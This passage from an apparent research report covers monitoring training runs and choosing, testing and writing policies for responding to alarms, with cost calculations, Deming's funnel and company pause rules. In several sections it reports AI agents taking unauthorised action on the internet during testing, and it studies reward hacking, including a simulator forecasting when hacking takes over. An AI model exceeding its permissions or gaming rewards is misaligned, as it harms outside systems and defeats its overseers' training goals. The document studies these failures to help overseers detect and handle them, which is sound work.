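Their monitor takes the change in attention weights over the last 500 steps and measures how widely it spreads over different directions. In the run with the most severe fault, one measure of this spread was 51% of its value in a healthy run by step 15,000. The same measure applied to the weights themselves was still at 96%, because the accumulated weights hid the recent change. At that point, loss and gradient norm were still falling and benchmark accuracy was rising. The loss did not start rising until about step 19,000.

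The monitor also helped locate the fault. A related attention measure was about 13% below the healthy run, while the reading from a separate monitor on the model's router, which assigns tokens to specialised subnetworks, differed by less than 0.6%. A team with both readings would know to examine attention rather than the router.

However, Huang and colleagues measured these deviations against a healthy run with the same settings, which a team training a single large model does not have. Healthy updates can also be concentrated in a few directions. The experiment shows that the signal appears early in a faulty run, but not how often an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off in healthy runs.

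Monitors without a specific target can miss a serious decline. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image models without labels on synthetic pictures made from three known factors, and measured at each checkpoint how well a simple readout could recover those factors from the model's internal features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout's accuracy dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling.

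Kakati then checked eleven signals that a team could compute without labels. After the decline began, eight of them had better values in the declining runs than in the runs that did not decline. Even the best pairings of signal and detection method, chosen with hindsight, raised a timely alarm in only 9 of 26 declines. One variant caught 23 to 25 of the 26, with at most one false alarm in 13 runs without a decline. But Kakati had computed it by mistake, using knowledge of the factors that would not be available in a real training run.

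In every declining run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came at or after the start of the decline and was typically no better than the final one, so rolling back to it would have restored a damaged model. The evidence comes from very small models and one image generator, so it doesn't show how common such hidden declines are elsewhere.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the chance that an alarm is right. Let B be the benefit of responding to a true alarm, compared with no response, and C the harm of responding to a false one. On average, responding gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so a team should act when

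pB > (1 − p)C

The chance p depends on how common failure is, as well as on the monitor. If a share f of runs fail, then

p = f × TPR / (f × TPR + (1 − f) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose that 10% of runs fail, and that the monitor catches 41% of failures and goes off in 20% of healthy runs. Of 1,000 runs, 100 fail and 41 of those set off the alarm, along with 180 of the 900 healthy runs. Only 41 of the 221 alarms are right, so p is about 19%, and B must be more than 180 / 41, or about 4.4, times C.

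| Share of runs that fail | Chance that an alarm is right | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 48 × C |
| 10% | 19% | 4.4 × C |
| 33%, as in the test | 51% | 0.98 × C |

The same monitor can therefore justify a response in a fragile experimental set-up but not in a well-tried one. A more accurate alarm changes the result as much as a higher failure rate. If the alarm caught 23 of 26 failures and gave one false alarm in 13 healthy runs, as in Kakati's unusable variant, p would be 56% at a failure rate of 10%, and a response could be justified even if B were slightly smaller than C.

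To apply the rule, a team has to measure B and C in the same unit, such as training steps for a rollback. If rolling back on a false alarm discards 500 steps and p is 19%, a rollback is worthwhile only if it saves more than about 2,200 steps, on average, when the alarm is right.

B depends on the response as well as the fault. A learning-rate cut that does nothing about a rounding error has a B of zero, so it isn't worth making however accurate the alarm is. If the response makes a real failure worse, B is negative. QK-Guard's normalisation, by contrast, did so little harm to healthy runs that an alarm could justify it even if only one in 200 alarms was right.

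The rule also assumes the team cares about the average result. This suits a laboratory that trains hundreds of small models. A company with one very expensive run might accept a worse average result to lower the chance of losing that run.

### What another reading is worth

Instead of acting on the first high reading, a team can wait for the next. Suppose that a real problem gives a second high reading with probability s, that a false alarm does so with probability q, and that waiting reduces the benefit of a correct response by D. The expected gains are:

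act at once: pB − (1 − p)C

wait, and act only if the next reading is also high: ps(B − D) − (1 − p)qC

If p = 0.19, B = 5 and C = 1, acting at once is just worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.14. If s is 0.9, q is 0.3 and the delay reduces the benefit of the response by 0.5, waiting has an expected gain of 0.53, almost four times as much. Under these assumptions, waiting remains better until the delay reduces the benefit by about 2.8, which is more than half.

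But the extra reading has to contain new information. Two readings ten steps apart may reflect the same unusual stretch of data. If q is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the second check fails to rule out most false alarms, and the gain from waiting drops to 0.04, which is less than the gain from acting at once. A different measurement, such as the loss on a fixed set of held-out text, may be more useful than repeating the one that set off the alarm.

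The harm from delay varies greatly between faults. If the team has saved a healthy checkpoint and the loss has just jumped, waiting wastes some steps, but the run can still be recovered. If rounding errors have been building up for thousands of steps, a short delay may lose most of the benefit of intervening, as it did when Su and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic too late.

### Deming's funnel

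Repeatedly responding to noise can make a healthy process worse. The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) with a funnel that drops marbles at a target. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) quotes the purpose as "to demonstrate the unbelievable losses from over adjustment".

The best policy for a stable process is the first rule of Deming's funnel experiment, which Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* gives as "Leave the funnel fixed, aimed at the target, no adjustment". The second rule can spoil a correct aim, though it sounds more responsible. If a marble lands 3 centimetres to the right of the target, the operator moves the funnel 3 centimetres to the left. If the funnel was already aimed correctly and the miss was due to chance, the next drop is aimed 3 centimetres off target.

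Let e₁ be the random error of one drop and e₂ that of the next, each with variance σ². After a full correction for the first error, the second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* gives the same figure. The correction doubles the variance and makes a typical miss 41% larger. Deming's other two rules are worse, because they make the errors grow without limit. One is to aim as far on the opposite side of the target as the last marble missed by, and the other is to aim at the spot where the last marble landed.

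The usual objection is that many processes aren't stable. *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) accepts that adjustment can increase variance but argues that this seldom happens in continuous industrial processes, where active control has worked very well for decades. If the target slowly drifts, a funnel left in place ends up far from it. The table shows the variance of the misses, in units of σ², for a fixed target and for one that moves randomly by about a fifth of σ between drops.

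| Policy | Fixed target | Drifting target |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.00 | 5.00 after 100 drops, and rising |
| Correct a fifth of each miss | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Correct each miss in full | 2.00 | 2.04 |

When the target drifts, even full correction eventually beats leaving the funnel alone, but a small correction is much better than either. The small correction works because it effectively averages over many drops, which cancels most of the noise but preserves the drift. *Deming's Funnel Problem* similarly recommends dropping several marbles without moving the funnel and then correcting for their average position. With ten drops, the remaining aiming error adds only a tenth to the variance.

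In training, the noise around a steady loss curve resembles the fixed target, and an accumulating rounding error resembles the drifting one. Reacting to noise can do more damage in training than at the funnel, because many teams' responses go in only one direction. Suppose a monitor gives two false alarms per 10,000 steps, the limit that one study of loss alarms in small transformers allowed. Over a run of 450,000 steps, that makes 90. If each one halves the learning rate and nobody restores it, ten are enough to cut it to about a thousandth of its original value.

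The funnel is also simpler than a training run because each adjustment takes full effect on the next drop. In training, the curvature of the loss or the behaviour of the model may take thousands of steps to respond to a change. *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) uses simple examples to show that the best control scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds and various costs. A team that doesn't know how long a change takes to work may repeat it before it has had any effect, as Rao and Advani's AI training manager did when it had no record of its earlier changes.

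### Choosing a response

The expected-cost rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a team can also pause or branch to find out whether the alarm is true. In the example with p = 0.19, B = 5 and C = 1, acting on every alarm gains an average of 0.14 per alarm. If an investigation could show for certain which alarms were true without delaying a needed response, the team would act only on those and gain 0.95. The investigation is therefore worth up to 0.81 per alarm, which equals (1 − p)C, the average harm from needless responses.

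| Response | Damage if the alarm is right | Knowledge of the cause | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and save a checkpoint | slow, or easy to undo | none needed | almost nothing |
| Pause | fast, or impossible to undo | unknown, but someone can investigate | idle hardware and delay |
| Branch | slow enough to compare two copies | one or two plausible remedies | extra computation |
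| Act | fast | known, with a remedy that works on it | small compared with the benefit |

Logging is the best choice for most alarms that are new or often wrong, such as the grokking alarm, which went off in half the held-out runs that did not grok. K2-Horizon's looser alarm similarly only notifies the team. If logging is the only response, though, somebody has to read the log, and reviewers may get used to dismissing alarms when four out of five are false.

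Branching suits a problem that develops slowly and has a plausible remedy. The team applies the remedy to one copy of the run, leaves another untreated, and keeps whichever does better, so a bad remedy doesn't ruin a healthy run. This works only if the difference shows up during the comparison, and some harm takes much longer to appear. Branching is also a poor choice when the behaviour itself is dangerous, because the untreated copy continues it.

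Acting without an investigation makes most sense when the team has seen the fault before, knows a remedy with few side effects, and can safely reverse the change afterwards. A rollback is easy to reverse if the team keeps the newer checkpoints, but a learning-rate cut is harder because the loss curvature may rise while the rate is low.

### Speed against restraint

The reason to act quickly is that some damage cannot be repaired later. New checkpoints may already contain the fault, and a shortcut may be harder to remove once the model relies on it, as in Xu's experiment with a video model. Speed matters even more if the model's actions can affect people or computers outside the training system, because restoring a checkpoint resets only the model.

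One reason for restraint is that p is low, because many loss spikes pass on their own and many standard responses don't address the cause. A response can also remove evidence. If a team rolls back after every spike, it never finds out which spikes would have passed, so it can't estimate the alarm's false-positive rate or the benefit of the rollback.

These arguments mostly apply to different alarms. For ordinary loss spikes, damage is usually reversible and false alarms are common, so the default should be to log the alarm, save a checkpoint and intervene only if the problem persists. For signs that a model is acting outside its permitted environment, B can be so large that a p of 2% is enough to justify acting. The best immediate response is usually to stop the activity without changing the model, which prevents further harm and preserves the evidence.

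It is harder to choose a response to reward hacking. Hacking can take over within a few dozen steps, but a poorly chosen penalty can ruin the run or hide the problem. A short pause to read flagged answers is a reasonable compromise, especially if the likely remedy is to repair the environment, because the team can then fix the loophole before further training reinforces the exploit.

### What a pause needs to be useful

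A pause stops further damage but doesn't explain the alarm. If nobody learns anything during the pause, the team faces the same decision afterwards and has lost time. Someone therefore needs to be available to investigate the cause, for example by testing the latest checkpoint on held-out data, repeating a few steps at higher precision or reading the answers that earned the most reward.

The team also needs to save the complete state of the run, or resuming it will itself be an intervention. If the data order changes, for example, the run may avoid the problem by chance, and the team may wrongly credit whatever it changed during the pause. In RL, the state also includes unfinished attempts and the condition of the environments.

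Pausing a large run is expensive even when it resumes perfectly. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model, which used 2.788 million processor-hours at a cost of $5.576 million, or $2 an hour. At that price, leaving 10,000 processors idle for a day costs $480,000. If p is 19% and the team would otherwise respond at once, a day's pause that settled the question would be worthwhile only if a needless response did at least $590,000 of harm. A half-hour investigation costs $10,000, so it makes sense to have people and tests ready before an alarm goes off. If the team can move jobs quickly, it can also reduce the cost by running other work on the hardware during the pause.

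When a model behaves dangerously, the cost of idle hardware matters little. Anthropic temporarily halted some RL in 2026 after AI agents in testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause could stop further attempts while staff investigated. A rollback could not have undone what the agents had already done to outside systems, and the restored model might have done it again in the same environment.

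### Company and EU rules on halting training

Anthropic once had a formal commitment to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the original text described the system as implicitly requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

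On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this framework with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would no longer keep the pause commitment, citing competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as current.

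Anthropic has still slowed down by choice since dropping the commitment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 November that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced a delay. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model to January 2027 and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for research that expands AI capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

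Delaying the start of a run is technically much simpler than pausing one partway through. The team has no half-trained model to preserve or optimiser state to restore, and it can use the time to change the set-up. The old commitment also concerned whether the company's safeguards were adequate for a more capable model, which is a different decision from the one a team faces after an alarm. A run with a smooth loss curve could have triggered the commitment, and a run could collapse without coming near a dangerous capability.

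The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, to be acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks before proceeding. This could require halting training, but the code lets companies choose the technical measures and does not prescribe a response to a particular training alarm.

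OpenAI's rule for suspected breaches of a critical security boundary is closer to a response policy, because it specifies who receives the alarm, what they must do and how long they have to show that the alarm was false. No company appears to have published a test of its pause rule, such as a drill that measured how quickly staff stopped a run and whether the run resumed correctly.

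## How to test a response policy before a frontier run

A team can find many of a response policy's weaknesses before an expensive run begins, and some of the rest once it is under way, with little risk to the run. The table lists five tests, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the alarm on saved logs | how often and how early it goes off | what the response would have changed |
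| Resume public checkpoints with different responses | short-term effects on a real model | effects on a failing run, if the checkpoints are healthy |
| Inject known faults into small runs | whether a response beats no action against those faults | how common the faults are at full scale |
| Run the policy silently beside a live run | alarm rate, delays and software errors in the real system | what its responses would have done |
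| Randomise between acceptable responses to real alarms | short-term effects at full scale | effects on the final model, since there is only one |

### Saved logs and public checkpoints

To replay an alarm, a program reads an old log one step at a time and records each alarm and the response the policy prescribes. It must not use data from later steps. The team should set thresholds on one group of runs and test them on another. Some runs have to be healthy so that the team can count false alarms. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a convenient source of such runs, with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent overall, with some outliers.

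The replay becomes less reliable after its first simulated intervention. If the policy would have rolled back at step 10,000, the log after that step records a run without the rollback. Logs also break off where engineers intervened, so they rarely show whether a spike would have passed on its own.

A team can try the response by resuming training from a public checkpoint. K2-Horizon has 380 of these, but only 68 are from its largest model, so the nearest one may be thousands of steps from a given spike. Even from a nearby checkpoint, the spike may not recur. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that a team can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally can't expect an exact repeat on another type of processor or a different release. The team should therefore compare its resumed copies with each other and not with the published log. If the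 checkpoint contains only weights, every copy also starts with an empty optimiser state, which itself disturbs training.

Even resumed copies can differ for reasons unrelated to the response. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a change of nominal size 0.00001 to the weights of a 77-million-weight model at step 2,000, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on identical batches. After 200 steps, the copies disagreed on 35.7% of next-token predictions, although their validation loss was nearly the same. On one set of 200 questions, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. When they made the same change at step 4,000, none of those answers changed.

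A team that tries a response at a sensitive checkpoint could easily mistake this divergence for an effect of the response. It needs a control copy with a negligible change and no response, to show how far two copies drift apart anyway. It should also test several checkpoints, because the sensitive period is hard to guess. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that sensitivity to tiny changes fades rapidly after an early chaotic phase. But in the three small-model runs that Liu and colleagues compared, the more sensitive checkpoint ranged from step 1,500 to step 3,500 of 5,000.

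### Faults and shocks in small runs

Injecting a fault ensures that the response has something to fix. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated chips that occasionally return a wrong result without reporting an error. Their alarm goes off when the size of the weight updates jumps, and the response recomputes the step. They trained clean runs, faulty runs without the response, and faulty runs with it.

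| Model size (weights) | Seeds | Loss, clean | Loss, faulty | Loss, faulty with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 12 | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 6 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The response clearly helped. At the chosen threshold, the alarm never went off in the clean runs, and the monitoring slowed training by only about 1%. A more sensitive threshold caught more faults but caused more unnecessary recomputation. But Altenbernd and colleagues switched the fault off during recomputation, so they never tested the response on a chip that was still faulty. They also injected a fault about once every 100 steps, far more often than faults occur in real training, and they tested no other response.

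The test needs to run long enough to reveal lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected computing errors into different parts of two small language models. Errors in some parts, such as the attention values, caused the largest immediate jumps in loss, which then faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. A team that judged responses by the first hundred steps could choose one that smooths out harmless jumps but misses lasting damage.

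Xia and colleagues also repeated the fault-free runs to measure ordinary variation. In one model, the loss differed between clean runs by up to 0.0093 during training but by less than 0.0005 at the end. A difference of 0.005 between twin runs could therefore be ordinary partway through training, but at the end it would be more than ten times the normal variation.

In a perturbation audit, experimenters disturb healthy runs on purpose and see which recover. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, did this in about 3,300 runs, using GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million weights and RL algorithms that control simulated robots. The shocks included multiplying the learning rate by ten for ten steps, hiding 5% of the tokens, and reversing the sign of 10% of the gradients. They count a run as collapsed if its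 performance stays more than two standard deviations below its earlier level for 100 steps.

On one robot task, a single spike in the learning rate permanently ruined training with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, kept learning, although all three had scored about the same before the shock. A good score therefore doesn't show that a run can tolerate a disturbance. Runs often recovered from shocks in the first 10–30% of training, but shocks in the last 10–30% frequently caused irreversible collapse. Late shocks also leave less time to recover, which may explain part of this difference.

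Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor that combines several signals, and its readings drifted before runs collapsed. But they found this by looking back from known collapses, and they present the result as descriptive, not as a basis for intervening. Their method may be more useful for testing responses than for raising alarms. A team can apply its planned response to healthy runs as a deliberate shock, for example by halving the learning rate at 20%, 50% and 80% of training. If some of those runs get worse, the team has directly measured the harm of responding to a false alarm.

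### Forecasting reward hacking before a run

Some changes are easier to make before training than after an alarm. *SimHack*, from October 2026, forecasts the step at which at least half of a model's attempts will be reward hacks. For each training problem, a simulator tracks the probability that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts and updates the probabilities based on which attempts would earn more reward than others on the same problem. The simulator also estimates from real runs how much a hack on one problem increases hacking on the others.

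The researchers collected 325 RL runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes that differed in settings such as model size, problem order, learning rate and number of attempts per problem. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast eight held-out recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. As a comparison, they used five of each recipe's ten real runs to predict the other five.

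| Forecast based on | Average error in median onset | Correlation with true ranking of recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Five real runs predict poorly because chance has a large effect on when hacking takes over. A team that tries a response on one run and sees hacking start 20% later has learned very little. SimHack averages over 100 simulated runs, which removes much of this noise. A cautious team would worry most about runs where hacking starts unusually early, but SimHack's advantage nearly disappeared in forecasts of such early onset, where its error score was 0.079 against 0.083.

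The researchers also used the simulator's forecasts to pick four problem orders from several they had designed by hand, then trained real models with them. Hacking took over 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, and before that point the models solved slightly more problems without hacking. This is good evidence that the selected orders helped, but one of the simpler orders put the problems most prone to hacking first, which may have made the selected orders look better by comparison.

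The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves compute when a team has three or more recipes to compare. But it relies on reference runs from the same environment, with the same problems and a loophole that the researchers could already detect. Using the simulator delayed hacking but did not eliminate it. The simulations contain no mid-run interventions, so a team forecasting the effect of a response would probably need reference runs that include it.

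### A trial with five arms

Suppose a team's policy is to restart after a loss alarm and halve the learning rate for 2,000 steps. To test it, the team trains many small runs, some with injected faults and some without, and saves their complete state often. At each alarm, it makes five branches:

- one continues with no action;
- one restarts from the latest checkpoint with no other change;
- one restarts with the halved learning rate;
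- one restarts with a different intervention, such as normalising the queries and keys;
- one restarts with the halved learning rate at a random time instead of at the alarm.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Restart against no action | the effect of going back and replaying some steps |
| Halved rate against plain restart | the effect of the lower learning rate |
| Halved rate against the other intervention | whether the choice of change matters |
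| Halved rate at the alarm against a random time | whether the alarm picks a useful moment |
| Halved rate against no action | whether the policy as a whole helps or harms |

The random intervention times should come from the steps at which the alarm went off in other runs, so that the random arm and the alarm arm intervene equally early on average. Wang and colleagues did not match the average timing in their grokking test.

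The twins must branch from a saved state, as QK-Guard's did. Training again from the same random seed is not enough. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1-billion-weight pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order, then gave the models the same safety training. They measured how closely any two models agreed on which jailbreaks worked. The correlation was 0.98 for models that shared one pretraining run but 0.84 for models from different repeats, barely above the 0.81 for models from different seeds. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic apparently produced different models.

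All branches should also see the same batches in the same order. When Liu and colleagues changed the batch order, the copies' losses on held-out text differed by about 0.5, compared with less than 0.06 after a tiny change to the weights. If the response includes reshuffling, a separate branch should apply only the reshuffle.

The trial needs healthy runs because, if every run is faulty, almost every alarm will be correct and the team won't see the harm false alarms do. Healthy runs that never set off the alarm are also useful, because the team can apply the response to a copy of each at a matched time and see how it affects ordinary training.

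The average difference in outcome between treated and untreated twins, taken over all alarms, directly estimates the net gain in the expected-cost rule. Counting only the pairs where the untreated twin failed and the treated one survived can suggest a benefit that doesn't exist, because chance alone can produce such pairs. If half of all runs fail after an alarm and the response does nothing, half the treated runs will still survive among the pairs whose untreated twin failed, and an equal number will fail where the untreated twin survived. A second untreated copy shows how often this happens without any response.

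### What to measure

A response can smooth the loss curve by making the model learn less, so the team should measure final capability on several benchmarks after both arms have used the same amount of computation. This total should include replayed steps, idle hardware and extra copies. Otherwise, a rollback will appear to use no extra computation.

Later stability matters because some damage appears only when the response ends. For example, a trial of a temporary learning-rate cut has to continue well past the return to the normal rate, because raising the rate again can itself cause a spike. The team can count further alarms and collapses during that period.

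The side effects of preventative steering showed that safety behaviour needs separate tests. It also varies a lot between runs. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models pretrained separately on the same data, and found that the same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs. Testers who search for attacks on one branch may therefore miss the weaknesses of another. Sampling several responses to each prompt in a fixed set makes the comparison between branches fairer. Testers can then search for attacks on each branch separately, with equal effort.

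### How many runs it takes

Suppose a team applies a response to n healthy runs and it harms none of them. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest harm rate that is still plausible given the result.

| Harm rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no harm in any |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
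| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing that a response is harmful takes more runs than seeing one bad outcome. Suppose the response ruins 10% of runs and no untreated run fails. In matched pairs, only the pairs in which exactly one twin fails count as evidence. If the response had no effect, each such failure would be equally likely to fall on either twin. Five failures would then all fall on the same side 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time, so the usual 5% standard requires six. The trial needs 78 pairs to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

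With five arms, that makes 390 branches, not counting the second untreated copies. The team should name its main comparison beforehand, because five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons and any of them could give a misleading result. The team will also need more branches if untreated runs sometimes fail. Distinguishing a failure rate of 15% from one of 5% takes about 140 unmatched runs per arm.

This is feasible for small models but not for larger ones. The runs in the SimHack dataset averaged about 28 GPU-hours, so 390 full runs would take about 11,000 GPU-hours. Branches would take less because they share their early training. For larger models, Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each 7-billion-weight pretraining run took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Ruling out a 1% harm rate with 299 such runs would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours.

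Outcomes measured on a scale can need fewer runs. In the models that Chang and colleagues tested, a model's average jailbreak rate typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data. With that much variation, a trial needs about 8 independent runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in safety, and about 47 to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point change. Twins that branch late should vary less, so they probably need fewer runs.

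### From small models to large ones

A small-model trial is useful only if its results carry over to larger models, and some do. The alarm threshold that Altenbernd and colleagues chose on a 60-million-weight model also worked on a model more than twenty times larger, and SimHack's forecasts carried over to a model about seven times larger.

The small model has to fail for the same reason as the large one. Su and colleagues, following Wortsman and colleagues' work on small-scale proxies, point out that a small network can become unstable even in 32-bit arithmetic, for example because its learning rate is too high. Before introducing low precision, they therefore chose settings that avoided such failures and a large batch to reduce noise. Without this step, a team might select a response that fixes an overly high learning rate and then rely on it to handle rounding errors.

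Zhang and colleagues report that larger GPT-2 models were disproportionately fragile to optimiser shocks, so a learning-rate change that is harmless in a small model may not be in a large one. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their larger model was less sensitive to tiny changes. After 1,000 steps, copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model disagreed on about 2% of predictions, compared with 27% for copies started from the small model's sensitive checkpoint. But the larger model had also trained on different data with different settings, so size may not be the reason.

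Running the trial at three or more model sizes, and writing down a prediction for the largest before testing it, gives the most convincing evidence. Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions, and how they would interpret the results, before each experiment. If the benefit shrinks or the harm grows with size, the team has a reason not to use the response on its frontier run. A steady benefit is encouraging, but a model with 375 billion weights is still almost 300 times larger than one with 1.3 billion. The choice of response is more likely to carry over than the exact failure rate, because a repair that removes the cause of a fault should work at any size where that cause is present.

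### Testing during the frontier run

In a silent test, the policy runs alongside the live run and records the actions it would take, but does not carry them out. Engineers should not see this record before they make their own decisions, or the two sets of decisions will not be independent. The test shows how often the alarm goes off at full scale, how long a reading takes to reach the right person, and where the policy's decisions differ from the engineers'. It can also catch simple faults, such as a threshold that no longer fits after the data changes.

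Once the policy is live, the team will sometimes be undecided between two alarm responses it considers safe, such as waiting 50 steps or restarting from the latest checkpoint. A program can then choose one at random and record the choice, which removes the bias that arises when engineers reserve the stronger response for the worst spikes. Random choice is unsuitable when one response is clearly better or when the model may be acting dangerously.

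Such a test can detect only large effects. A team needs roughly 27 alarms per response to show that one response cuts the share of spikes that recur from 80% to 40%. It also has to count repeated failures at one place as a single case, because they share a cause. The outcome has to be short-term, such as whether the loss stays normal for the next 1,000 steps, because every response in the run contributes to the same final model. None of these tests can cover failures that occur once in a thousand runs.

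### What to fix in writing

The written policy should define each alarm exactly, including the statistic, the threshold, how many readings in a row must cross it, and which events, such as a change of data, require a new threshold. Otherwise, engineers may adjust the threshold after seeing an alarm, and the measured false-positive rate will no longer apply.

For each alarm, the policy should list the permitted responses, their sizes, and how to reverse them. A team can test "halve the learning rate for 2,000 steps, then raise it back over the next 1,000", but "lower the learning rate" is too vague. An engineer may still need to improvise in an emergency, but should record the reason and treat the new response as untested.

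Automatic responses need a limit. K2-Horizon's monitor had none, and its largest run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times. A policy could allow three restarts from the same checkpoint and then page an engineer. It could also cap the computation used for replays, for example at 1% of the run's planned total.

The policy should name the person who decides, a deputy, and the time they have to respond. It also needs a default response to each alarm in case neither answers.

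Finally, the team should decide in advance when to stop intervening. If two different permitted responses fail on the same problem, the team should pause and look for the cause instead of trying a third. If a response works no better than taking no action over a set number of trials, the team should withdraw it and only log that alarm until there is a better response to test.
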